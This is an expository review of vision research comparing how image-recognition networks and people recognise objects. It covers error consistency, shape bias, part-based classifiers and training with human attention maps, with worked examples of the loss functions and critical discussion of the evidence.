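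They then divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people, and compared three families of networks. On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks failed more like people than vision transformers did, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures. On severely distorted pictures, the transformers failed more like people. Under heavy blur and noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Networks trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP and BLIP, did well at both levels of distortion.

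The more accurate family appears less human-like when tested only on mild distortions, but more human-like when tested only on severe ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape partly intact, so a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape can find the same pictures difficult for different reasons. Severe distortion removes the fine texture, which makes the difference between them visible.

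The evidence is limited because only four people took part in each condition, the three families differ in training as well as design, and the transformer family includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Still, people agreed with each other more than with nearly any network, even on mildly distorted pictures. Architecture seems to matter more here than it did for judged similarity, since networks of the same family had similar patterns of agreement with people.

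### Overall shape

People outperform networks most clearly when only an object's overall shape is available. In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the whole picture, which preserved the details but destroyed the usual outline.

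No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. These results show a gap between people and networks, but they don't show whether the gap is larger or smaller for more accurate networks.

University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes tests in which commercial AI systems recognised an outline drawing of a banana and a silhouette of a bear. These few easy cases show that such systems can use shape, but they are compatible with a lower average over 48 categories.

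Researchers often measure reliance on shape with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on pictures of this kind. When the outline was the only clue to shape, the networks classified correctly by shape on 35% of trials and by texture on 27%, a shape bias of 56%. People told to go by shape were right on 87% of trials. The tests differed because such networks can't be instructed to attend to shape, but even the networks' correct answers by shape and texture together made up only about 62% of trials.

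A bias of this sort is a ratio, so it is a poor measure of how well a network recognises shapes. A network that correctly identified objects by shape on 87% of trials and by texture on 68% in separate tests would also have a ratio of 56%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a more direct test. It presents pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same patches in different arrangements, so local texture doesn't help to tell them apart. Networks that did well on this test also tended to do well on others that depend on shape, including recognising objects through noise.

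A BagNet performed at chance on the rearranged patches, as expected of a network that cannot process how distant parts are arranged. Yet BagNet33 was the most human-like network in the animal experiment by Fel and colleagues. Evidently, a network does not need to represent overall shape to recognise more of the animals as more of their pixels appear. Both results can be correct, but they make it hard to rank networks by a general likeness to human vision.

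### What else differs between the networks

The 16-point gap in alignment between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt could come from architecture, size or training recipe, since the two networks differ in all three. A survey of 84 networks also provides fewer than 84 independent pieces of evidence, because many of the networks belong to the same few families. Xu and colleagues found that networks in the same family resemble each other in how they agree with people, most clearly among convolutional networks.

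*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* addresses this problem with an experiment, training new networks instead of surveying existing ones. Within each test, Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the objective. One part of the objective rewards a network for naming the class of a picture, as ordinary training does. The other rewards it for learning which pictures are probable. Both parts use the same class scores, which give the usual class probabilities and also the probability of the picture, which is proportional to the sum of the scores' exponentials. A number α sets the balance between the two parts, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure modelling of the pictures.

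They trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The most human-like network always lay between the two extremes, but not in the same place:

| Comparison with people | Most human-like α |
|---|---|
| Important regions in ClickMe | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted patches | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty about ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

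The best values of α were around 0.5 to 0.6 for both errors on distorted pictures and the use of shape. Shape bias kept rising with α, but the best value for shape lies in the middle, apparently because the comparison also takes accuracy into account.

The gloss test shows that comparing finished networks can mislead. An earlier study had found that a network trained to model pictures predicted human judgements of gloss better than a network trained to classify, and researchers took this as evidence in favour of modelling pictures. But the two networks also had different architectures. With the architecture fixed, training only to classify gave better predictions than training only to model pictures, and a mixture of the two gave better predictions than either of the original networks.

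Training only for correct labels never produced the most human-like network. The best mixture for one measure was not the best for another, so a network tuned to use the same image regions as people would not be the one that best reproduces their uncertainty. The experiment used one type of architecture, and its ImageNet tests used compressed images to keep training manageable, so the exact values may not carry over to other networks.

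### Faults in the measurements

Errors in the ImageNet labels could produce part of the trend. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that recent networks may owe some of their accuracy to shortcuts, meaning clues that work in ImageNet but have little to do with the object. If about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues judged, a classifier that always named the object correctly would score at most about 88%, only two points above ConvNeXt. To score higher, a network has to predict some of the wrong labels. At that level, higher accuracy and lower human alignment might both come from learning the peculiarities of the dataset, and the survey would then provide little evidence about networks that are truly better at recognising objects.

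The gradient maps are another possible source of error. Fel and colleagues chose them because they needed one method that ran quickly on all 84 networks without separate settings for each. But some architectures may have noisier gradients than others, and noise lowers a map's correlation with any other map. Dividing by the agreement between people corrects for noise in the human maps but not in the network's.

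ConvNeXt's score is 58% of DenseNet121's, and a difference in map noise alone could produce a gap of that size. As a rough rule, a correlation shrinks with the square root of a map's reliability, which is 1 for a map without noise. If two networks used the same regions as people to the same extent, but their maps had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 (invented figures), the second would score about 61% as high as the first. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the animal experiment found a similar trend without using any gradient maps of the networks.

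Even if alignment really does decline as accuracy rises, that would not show that more accurate networks are harder to understand. Colin and colleagues found that networks tended to be easier to understand when they agreed more with people about broad similarity, but found no significant link between ease of understanding and using the same image regions as people.

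## Training a network to recognise objects by their parts

Training a network with a perceptual prior and comparing it with an ordinary network tests the prior more directly than a survey can. Zhou and colleagues did this for the assumption that people recognise an object by its parts. Their network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one at naming both bird species and facial expressions. It is less clear whether the prior caused the gain, or whether the weight the network gives each part explains its decisions.

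### Recognition by components

The assumption comes from psychology. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people divide an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, and match each piece to one of at most 36 simple solids called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. Biederman compared geons to the 44 or so speech sounds that make up every English word. The arrangement of the pieces also matters, since moving a cup's curved handle from the side of the cylinder to across the top makes it a pail.

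There are about 75,000 ways to join two geons and 154 million ways to join three, but Biederman's generous estimate is that a person can tell apart about 30,000 objects. If real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, two or three geons should be enough to identify most of them.

To test this, Biederman and colleagues showed 48 people line drawings of common objects for a tenth of a second each, some with components missing. Some objects needed six or nine components to look complete, but people named them with almost 90% accuracy from only three or four. In another experiment, the researchers deleted lines where components meet, so that viewers could no longer identify the components. Most of these drawings remained unrecognisable even after five seconds. People recognised the objects much better when the deleted lines came from the middle of a component's edge.

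These experiments support recognition by parts in general, but Biederman notes that they do not test the set of 36 geons. The theory also covers only how people first roughly name an object, for example as a chair or an elephant. Biederman left the wood thrush out of the count of objects because people cannot readily tell it from a sparrow, and advised caution about faces, for which people may have evolved special mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues tested their network on bird species and facial expressions, so the theory gives little reason to expect an advantage on either task.

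### Finding the parts

The network begins with a ResNet101 backbone, pretrained on ImageNet, which turns a picture into a grid of features. The researchers choose the number of parts, K, which was six for faces and five for birds. The parts are not marked in the training pictures, so the network has to find them using only the class labels, a task called unsupervised part discovery.

During training, the network learns one vector, c_j, for each part j. If s is the list of features at some position in the grid, the probability that this position belongs to part j is

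p_j = exp(−‖(s − c_j)/α_j‖² / 2) / Σ_k exp(−‖(s − c_k)/α_k‖² / 2)

where the sum runs over all K parts, and α_j is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If a position lies at scaled distances of 1, 2 and 3 from three part vectors, its probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The network then averages the features over the whole grid once for each part, giving more weight to positions that probably belong to that part. After subtracting the part vector and rescaling, this gives one list of features per part, Z_j.

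Zhou and colleagues found that the classification loss alone did not produce meaningful parts, so they added a regulariser:

L_occurrence = average over all pictures and parts of |ln(P + 0.00001)|

P is the part's highest probability anywhere in the picture, after some blurring to reduce the influence of single stray positions. A part with a P of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the average, and one with a P of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is therefore lowest when every part appears in every picture.

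### Weighing the parts

The second stage is a mixture of experts, a design from the early 1990s in which several small networks each make a prediction and another network decides how much each prediction counts. Here each part has its own expert, which predicts the class from that part's features alone. The deciding network, called the gate, takes the features of all the parts and produces K weights that add up to one. The final prediction is

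f(x) = w_1 f_1(Z_1) + … + w_K f_K(Z_K)

where f_j is the prediction of expert j and w_j is its weight. These weights are the network's explanation of its decision: for example, that the head counted for half and the tail for a tenth.

To stop a single part from taking nearly all the weight, Zhou and colleagues added a penalty to the gate's loss:

L_gate = cross-entropy of f(x) + (γ/K) · Σ_j (w_j − 1/K)²

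The penalty is zero when all the weights equal 1/K. The parameter γ controls its strength, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 1. For example, the experts for a bird's head, wing and tail might assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to the correct species.

| Weights (head, wing, tail) | Combined probability | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.445 |
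| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.342 | 0.029 | 0.371 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

Without the penalty, the gate does best by putting all the weight on the head. With the penalty, the spread-out weights in the second row have the lowest total of the three, although the network then gives the correct answer a lower probability. The weights therefore reflect the researchers' preference for using several parts as well as how informative each part is.

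The weighted sum has no term for how the parts are arranged, which Biederman considered essential. Some of this information may still reach the experts, because each position in the last layers of ResNet101 draws on a large area of the picture.

### The earlier method and its prior

Zhou and colleagues took the first stage from *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020), which uses the same formula to assign positions to parts. Huang and Li's network multiplies each part's features by a weight, adds up the weighted features and applies a single classifier to the sum. Zhou and colleagues' main change to the architecture was to give each part its own expert.

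Huang and Li also simplified the prior by assuming that a part is either clearly present or clearly absent in a picture. Its highest probability in each picture is then nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a graph of these values across many pictures is U-shaped. The researcher chooses how often the part should be present. Training then sorts the values from a batch of pictures and penalises their distance from the values expected under the chosen curve.

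Suppose a bird's legs are visible in two of four pictures, and the network finds them with a probability of 0.99 in those two and 0.01 in the others. Under Zhou and colleagues' regulariser, the average penalty for this part is 2.3, and the network can reduce it only by labelling something else as legs. With a U-shaped prior in which legs appear in half the pictures, the distance between the network's probabilities and the prior is only about 0.01, before a logarithmic rescaling that Huang and Li use to stabilise training.

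For birds and faces, however, Huang and Li set their prior so that each part appears in 99.9% of pictures, which makes it almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' prior. The difference matters for more varied collections such as iNaturalist, which contains 5,089 species of plants and animals. For that collection, Huang and Li's setting corresponds to each part appearing in about two thirds of pictures.

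### Does the prior improve accuracy?

Zhou and colleagues compared their network with ordinary ones, all pretrained on ImageNet. For birds, they also compared it with a method that uses mutual-channel loss, a training objective designed for telling similar classes apart.

| Network | FER-2013 (faces) | CUB-200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70.47% | 84.45% |
| ResNet101 | 71.44% | 85.02% |
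| Zhou and colleagues | 73.67% | 86.66% |
| Mutual-channel loss | not tested | 87.30% |

The part-based network correctly classified about 80 more faces and 95 more birds than ResNet101. These differences are probably too large to come only from the choice of test pictures. But a network's score can also change when it is trained again, and Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The bird result also depends on a weak baseline. Huang and Li trained an ordinary ResNet101 on the same birds and reached 87.7%, which is better than both Zhou and colleagues' baseline and their part-based network. The two baselines differ by 2.7 points, more than the 1.6 points that Zhou and colleagues gained by adding parts. Huang and Li's own part-based network reached 87.3%, slightly below their baseline. On photographs of celebrities' faces, both of their networks scored 91.5%. On iNaturalist, parts raised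 accuracy from 61.1% to 64.8%. (Huang and Li's headline gain of 5.7 points also includes the benefit of applying the part-based network to the whole picture and not just a central crop.)

Even where accuracy rose, the prior may not have caused it. Zhou and colleagues added five or six experts and a gate to the backbone, and these could improve accuracy without any assumption about parts. They report no accuracy figures with either regulariser removed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the added components. A fairer comparison would keep the experts and the gate and set the weights of both regularisers to zero.

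When Huang and Li removed their regulariser in the experiment on celebrity faces, accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%. But the average error in using the parts to locate the eyes, nose and mouth rose from 8.4% to 12.3% of the distance between the eyes. In this case, the regulariser made the parts more meaningful but had little effect on accuracy. If the same is true of Zhou and colleagues' very similar regulariser, most of their gain in accuracy came from something else.

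### Do the weights explain the decisions?

Zhou and colleagues tested the weights by leaving out parts. On the bird task, the network was still 79.84% accurate with only its two most heavily weighted parts, neck/crown and back/wing. With only the two least heavily weighted parts, leg/tail/beak and background, accuracy fell to 3.26%. On faces, accuracy was 66.70% with the four most heavily weighted of the six parts and 17.47% with the other two, which is worse than always answering "happy".

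The weights therefore separate the parts the network needs from those it can do without, but they are a less reliable measure of how much each part contributes. Leg/tail/beak has an average weight of 0.176, more than half that of neck/crown, yet the network can identify hardly any birds from those parts alone. This may be because the network was never trained on birds with most of their parts missing. Retraining it on the remaining parts would be a fairer test.

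A comparison of the average weights with and without the penalty suggests another reason:

| Part | No penalty (γ = 0) | With penalty (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neck/crown | 0.5039 | 0.3296 |
| Back/wing | 0.2283 | 0.2461 |
| Belly/breast | 0.2611 | 0.2404 |
| Leg/tail/beak | 0.0044 | 0.1760 |
| Background | 0.0022 | 0.0079 |

Without the penalty, the network made almost no use of legs, tails and beaks. Zhou and colleagues considered this a fault, because Wikipedia descriptions of bird species often mention these features, and they cite it as proof that the penalty is necessary. But they also present the network's agreement with such descriptions as evidence that it recognises birds as experts do. Since they used the penalty to correct a disagreement with the experts, some of the agreement comes from the penalty rather than from what the network learned about birds. The penalty does not fully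 determine the weights, though. It also pulls the background's weight towards 0.2, but that weight stayed below 0.01, presumably because relying on the background would have reduced accuracy too much.

The parts are also not quite the ones people would choose. "Leg/tail/beak" combines three separate parts of a bird, and one of the parts found in faces covers both the mouth and the eyebrows. Under Biederman's theory, these would all be separate parts because they aren't connected.

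For faces, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the importance of the learned parts in 60 test pictures, and the average rating was 4.21 out of 5. This suggests that the parts cover areas people think are relevant to facial expressions, but the researchers did not include parts from another method for comparison or ask whether participants understood the network's decisions.

Participants also ranked the parts by importance. On average, the network's top four included 78.17% of each participant's top four, which Zhou and colleagues call a high level of consistency. But with only six parts, two random choices of four would share 2.67 parts on average, or 66.7%. The network and the participants shared an average of 3.13, less than half a part more than chance. One of the six was a leftover category, "other parts", which had the lowest average weight in the network. If the participants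 and the network had both left it out and chosen at random from the other five, their top fours would have overlapped by 80% on average. The result is weak evidence that the network and the participants rank the meaningful parts of a face in the same way.

### When parts are hidden or missing

The assumption that every part appears in every picture is reasonable for a collection of mostly unobstructed birds or cropped faces. It fails when something hides part of the object, when the object faces away, or when the classes have different parts, as with snakes, which have no legs. People cope well with missing parts, as Biederman's incomplete drawings showed, so the regulariser is also a poor description of human vision. Zhou and colleagues leave to future work the tasks where recognition by parts may not hold. A U-shaped prior only partly solves the problem. Huang and Li found many failures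 on iNaturalist, where their network sometimes did not group positions into sensible parts. They suggested that a single curve could not describe how often each part occurs across more than 5,000 species.

Later methods relax the assumption. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) requires each part of the object to appear at least once in a batch of pictures, and only the background to appear in all of them. In the example of the four birds, this gives a penalty of 0.01 for the legs. The method also drops the assumption, common in earlier methods, that a part is compact and occurs once per picture. That assumption holds for a beak but not for a branch or a plant with ten flowers. Instead, the method penalises the total length of the boundaries between parts, which allows a part to have any shape and consist of several pieces.

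PDiscoFormer weights every part equally by averaging the class scores from all the parts. Zhou and colleagues' gate would do the same if its penalty were extremely strong. PDiscoFormer also leaves out whole parts at random during training, so that it cannot rely on just one.

Aniraj and colleagues compared several methods on PartImageNet, whose 158 classes include snakes, cars and aeroplanes. With eight parts, Huang and Li's method was 74.2% accurate, PDiscoNet 88.6% and PDiscoFormer 89.8%. PDiscoNet, from 2023, only requires each part to appear somewhere in each batch. On birds, where most parts are usually visible, Huang and Li's method was at most two percentage points behind PDiscoNet, and with four parts it was ahead. These results are what one would expect if Huang and Li's stricter prior reduces accuracy most when classes have different parts, but the methods also differ in other ways.

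PDiscoFormer was 88.7% to 89.1% accurate on birds, depending on the number of parts, which is higher than any network in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Much of this accuracy comes from its backbone, the vision transformer DINOv2. With a ResNet101 backbone, PDiscoFormer reached at most 84.3% on birds, and its accuracy on flowers fell from over 99% to below 9%. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that older kinds of backbone still need strong assumptions about the shape of parts, whereas DINOv2 has learned enough about objects to do without them.

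They also removed each term of the loss in turn, which Zhou and colleagues did not do. With 16 parts, removing the requirement that each part appear in the batch raised accuracy on birds slightly, from 88.7% to 89.0%, but the parts matched the annotated anatomy much less well. This agrees with Huang and Li's result. However, accuracy fell to 80.2% without the boundary penalty and to 83.7% without a term that keeps the parts the same when the picture is rotated, shifted or resized. A prior about parts can therefore improve accuracy, but the evidence is for priors about the shape and stability of parts, not about how often they occur.

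*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses neither class labels nor a fixed set of parts for each picture. Its network learns 1,024 part concepts and describes each picture with at most 16 of them, so the description of a snake need not include legs. Each position in the picture belongs to exactly one concept, and a short code records how the part looks, such as what type of wheel it is. The network is trained to reconstruct the backbone's summary of the whole picture from this description alone. A simple classifier applied to the reconstructed summary was 83.2% accurate on ImageNet, against 83.4% for the original DINOv2 summary. On four collections of similar classes, including birds, accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points.

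This is good evidence that describing an image by its parts can preserve nearly all the information needed to classify it. The whole decision is still not easy to follow, because a small transformer combines the parts before the classifier gives its answer. By contrast, a reader can check the last step of Zhou and colleagues' network by multiplying and adding.

### Does a part's score come from that part?

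All these methods assume that the features at a bird's head describe the head. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, show that in vision transformers those features also describe the rest of the bird. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of one part, such as the colour of the wings, from the features of another, such as the head. With a recent backbone, DINOv3, these classifiers worked almost as well as ones that used the features of the part itself.

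Some of this overlap could arise because head and wing colours are often correlated in real birds. To check, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with features that a transformer had computed from one part alone. The right part then had a much larger advantage, so most of the overlap came from the transformer mixing information between parts. A high weight on the head may therefore reflect evidence from the wings.

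Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much part-based classifiers depend on this mixing. When they made PDiscoFormer process each part separately, its accuracy on birds fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Some of the drop occurred because the network had not been trained on isolated parts. Retraining its last layers under the new conditions raised accuracy to 85.1%, so separate parts contain most of the information needed to identify a bird. The original network's explanations were still misleading. When they painted over a part with a uniform colour, the explanation still assigned that part about two thirds of its original evidence.

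Zhou and colleagues' ResNet101 backbone works differently from a transformer, but it also combines information from a large area of the picture before the network forms its parts. Their removal test deleted a part's features but left its pixels in the picture, so it could not show whether those features contained information from outside the part.

Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that avoids the problem by processing each of six parts separately. It adds up a score for each part and a score for each pair of parts, so evidence from combining two parts counts only towards the pair. Each part counts in proportion to its share of the object, so a part that is not visible has no weight. The pair scores bring the network a little closer to Biederman's theory, but they depend on how the two parts look and not on where they are, because the network moves each part to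 the centre of the grid before processing it.

The contribution IsoPartFormer assigned to each part was a good guide to the effect of removing that part from the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.34 for PDiscoFormer. On birds, IsoPartFormer was 91.9% accurate, compared with 92.6% for the same network when information could flow freely between parts. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on aircraft and 1.7 on cars, but rose by 0.3 on cats and dogs. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that explanations can be faithful without a loss of accuracy. That is true in comparison with the other part-based classifiers they tested, several of which had smaller backbones, but on most of the collections their own network was slightly less accurate when its parts were kept separate.

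## Training networks to rely on the regions people rely on

Training can change which regions of a picture a network relies on without changing the network's design. Researchers compare the network's importance map with a human one and add the difference to the loss. On ImageNet this has usually raised accuracy slightly, and it can help much more when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. It is less certain that the human maps themselves cause the gains, or that a network with a human-like map uses a picture as people do.

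### Penalising irrelevant regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a mask that marks the pixels that should not matter. For one picture, their loss is

L = −ln p_correct + λ₁ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k ln p_k)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first term is cross-entropy and the last penalises large weights θ. In the middle term, x_d is the brightness of pixel d, p_k is the probability of class k, and A_d is 1 if the mask marks the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term grows when slightly brightening an irrelevant pixel would change the log probabilities.

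The loss does not reward large gradients in the relevant regions, because nobody knows how large they should be. When a network gives one class a probability near 1, a small change to any single pixel has little effect on the output, so even important pixels can have small gradients.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network was 55% accurate on the test pictures, compared with 96% on digits without squares. With the penalty applied to the square, accuracy rose to about 96%.

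Researchers usually choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out pictures, but that does not work if those pictures contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

The method can work with very few masks. In one test, either of two rules could classify a set of tiny artificial pictures. Masks on 50 of the pictures (0.2% of the set) made the network switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of the masked pictures. Masks that penalised reliance on everything except the four corners let a network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures instead of almost 10,000. This fits the theory that a correct prior helps most when pictures are scarce. But the researchers had designed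 these pictures and knew exactly which pixels mattered.

### Training attention on human clicks

For natural photographs, someone has to mark the regions. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, used the maps from the ClickMe game to train an attention module, a component that multiplies a network's features by learned weights so that some positions and some kinds of feature count for more. They added modules to six layers of a ResNet-50 and used the loss

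L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_l ‖ R_l/‖R_l‖ − A_l/‖A_l‖ ‖

where A_l is the strength of attention at each position in layer l, and R_l is the human map shrunk to the same size. Dividing each map by its own length removes differences in scale.

The table gives top-1 accuracy for networks trained only on pictures from ClickMe and for networks trained on all of ImageNet, where about 15% of the pictures had human maps.

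| Network | ClickMe pictures | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3% | 71.4% |
| With attention, no human maps | 46.1% | 72.7% |
| With attention, boxes | 41.9% | 72.8% |
| With attention, human maps | 50.7% | 73.8% |

The human maps added 4.6 points on the smaller set and 1.1 on the larger one. The gain may have been smaller on the larger set because it had more pictures or because most of them had no map.

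As a control, Linsley and colleagues replaced each human map with a rectangle drawn around the regions that players had marked. Training with the rectangles reduced accuracy on the smaller set and made almost no difference on the larger one, so the benefit came from the detail of the human maps and not just from the rough location of the object.

When the researchers left out the attention module and applied the human maps directly to the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, top-1 accuracy on the smaller set rose by 2.4 points, but the network's features agreed less with the maps than before.

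Collecting the maps took a lot of organising. Over almost eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps, and the top scorers won gift cards. Each round lasted at most seven seconds, so the players spent no more than about 920 hours playing in total. Maps of medical images would cost more each because the annotators have to be experts.

### The neural harmonizer's loss

Fel and colleagues wanted a method that needs no special module and works with any network that has a gradient. Their neural harmonizer applies the penalty to the gradient map itself:

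L = λ₁ · Σ_i ‖ [z(P_i(g))]⁺ − [z(P_i(h))]⁺ ‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map and h is the human map. P_i shrinks a map to level i of a pyramid, z standardises it, and the plus sign keeps only its positive values.

The map g is already a gradient, so finding out how it would change if a weight changed requires the gradient of a gradient. Suppose a network has one pixel x and two weights, v and w, and its score is S = v·w·x. The importance of the pixel is ∂S/∂x = v·w. If the human map gives the pixel an importance of h, a simple penalty is (v·w − h)². To reduce it by adjusting w, the training program needs

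∂/∂w (v·w − h)² = 2v(v·w − h)

Training therefore differentiates first with respect to the pixels and then with respect to the weights. A deep network needs one backward pass to compute the map of pixel gradients and another through that computation, which slows each training step. Linsley and colleagues avoided the extra pass because their attention values are computed in the network's ordinary forward pass.

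Standardisation subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It is there because human maps contain click probabilities and gradient maps can have any scale. Take a picture of only four pixels:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Positive part | 1.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
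| Network's map | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Standardised | 0 | −0.82 | 1.63 | −0.82 |
| Positive part | 0 | 0 | 1.63 | 0 |

The distance between the two positive parts is √(1.63² + 1.63²), or 2.31. Without standardisation, the distance between the original maps would be 31.4, and the network could reduce it to 0.6 by making all its gradients a hundred times smaller, even though the bottom left pixel would still be the most important one.

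Human maps are noisy outside regions of above-average importance, so the loss keeps only positive values to limit the comparison to those regions. If training changes the network's map to 30, 0, 10 and 0, the penalty falls to zero. The second most important pixel still differs between the two maps, but this does not affect the loss.

The pyramid deals with another weakness of human maps, which is that players do not click with pixel precision. Suppose a person marks only the first of four pixels in a row. One network's map marks only the second pixel, and another's marks only the fourth. At full size both maps are equally far from the human one, at 2.45. If neighbouring pixels are then averaged in pairs, the distance is zero for the near miss and 1.41 for the clear miss. Adding up the levels therefore penalises the clear miss more. (The real pyramid blurs the map before shrinking it.)

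The other two terms are the same as in Ross and colleagues' loss. For the many ImageNet pictures without a human map, the training program leaves out the harmonizing term.

### Results for four networks

Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT) with this loss. The ViT's alignment with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy improved by about 4%. They report similar improvements for VGG16 and ResNet50. EfficientNetB0 also became much better aligned, but its accuracy barely changed.

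Some or all of the ViT's gain in accuracy may come from its training recipe rather than the harmonizing term. Fel and colleagues compared the harmonized networks with ordinary ones that the original developers had already trained. They trained the harmonized networks with their own recipe, which included mixup (blending pairs of pictures) and label smoothing (making the target answers slightly less certain). They checked that ResNet50 and VGG16, trained with this recipe but without the harmonizing term, matched their published accuracy, but they report no such check for the ViT or EfficientNetB0.

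The results for ResNet50 and VGG16 are better evidence that harmonising does not reduce accuracy. The recipe is also unlikely to explain the rise in alignment, since none of the 84 ordinary networks exceeded 38%. Fel and colleagues did not test harmonising on the largest models, such as CLIP, because of the training cost. They suspect that such models might need more human maps.

### Detecting synthetic faces

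Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, used human maps to train networks to tell photographs of faces from artificial ones. They avoided the gradient of a gradient by using class activation maps. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of feature maps f_1 to f_N, and the classifier gives each one a weight for each class. The class activation map is the weighted sum

s = f_1·w_1 + f_2·w_2 + … + f_N·w_N

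which needs only a forward pass. The loss gives equal weight to cross-entropy and to the squared distance between this map and the human one, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1.

The human maps came from 363 people, who each saw pairs of faces, chose the real or the artificial one, and marked the regions that supported their choice. Boyd and colleagues kept only the annotations from correct answers, which left 1,821 training pictures. They trained each network ten times and tested it on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 artificial ones from six generators.

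They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random artificial face as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the six generators, the results were:

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary, 7 times the pictures | CYBORG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Inception v3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
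| Xception | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training on 1,821 pictures with human maps improved the detectors more than training on seven times as many pictures without maps. Human maps also helped more than automatic outlines of the facial features, so they supplied more than the location of the face. The detectors still performed poorly. Even with human maps, none of the four scored above 0.51 on pictures from one generator, StarGANv2.

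Contrary to the averages, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 did better with the extra pictures than with human maps on faces from StyleGAN2 and its close relative StyleGAN2-ADA. Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as unseen during training, but StyleGAN2 also produced many of the artificial training faces. More data therefore seems to have helped more than human maps when the test faces resembled the training faces, and less when they did not.

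### Do the human maps cause the gain?

A penalty on importance maps might improve a network simply by making the training data harder to fit. Researchers can test this by training the same network with maps that contain no human knowledge.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied networks that answer written questions about pictures. Such networks often rely on the question alone. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sport in training, a network can answer "tennis" without using the picture. The researchers trained networks with two existing methods, HINT and SCR, which reward reliance on the regions people consider relevant, and used a test in which the common answers differ from those in training.

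| Maps used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Based on human judgements | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training with random maps worked as well as training with human ones. Even a penalty that ignored the picture and pushed every answer's score towards zero gave 48.9% accuracy. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that they worked by making the network rely less on which answers were common. When the same answers were common in training and test, using human maps reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

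Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that a better loss can make human maps more useful. They trained networks to match the maps, answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, and give those regions little weight. When the distribution of answers differed between training and test, accuracy was up to 4.7 points higher than with earlier methods, and random maps did not produce the improvement. Shrestha and colleagues' result is therefore a serious problem for particular methods, but it does not show that human maps are useless.

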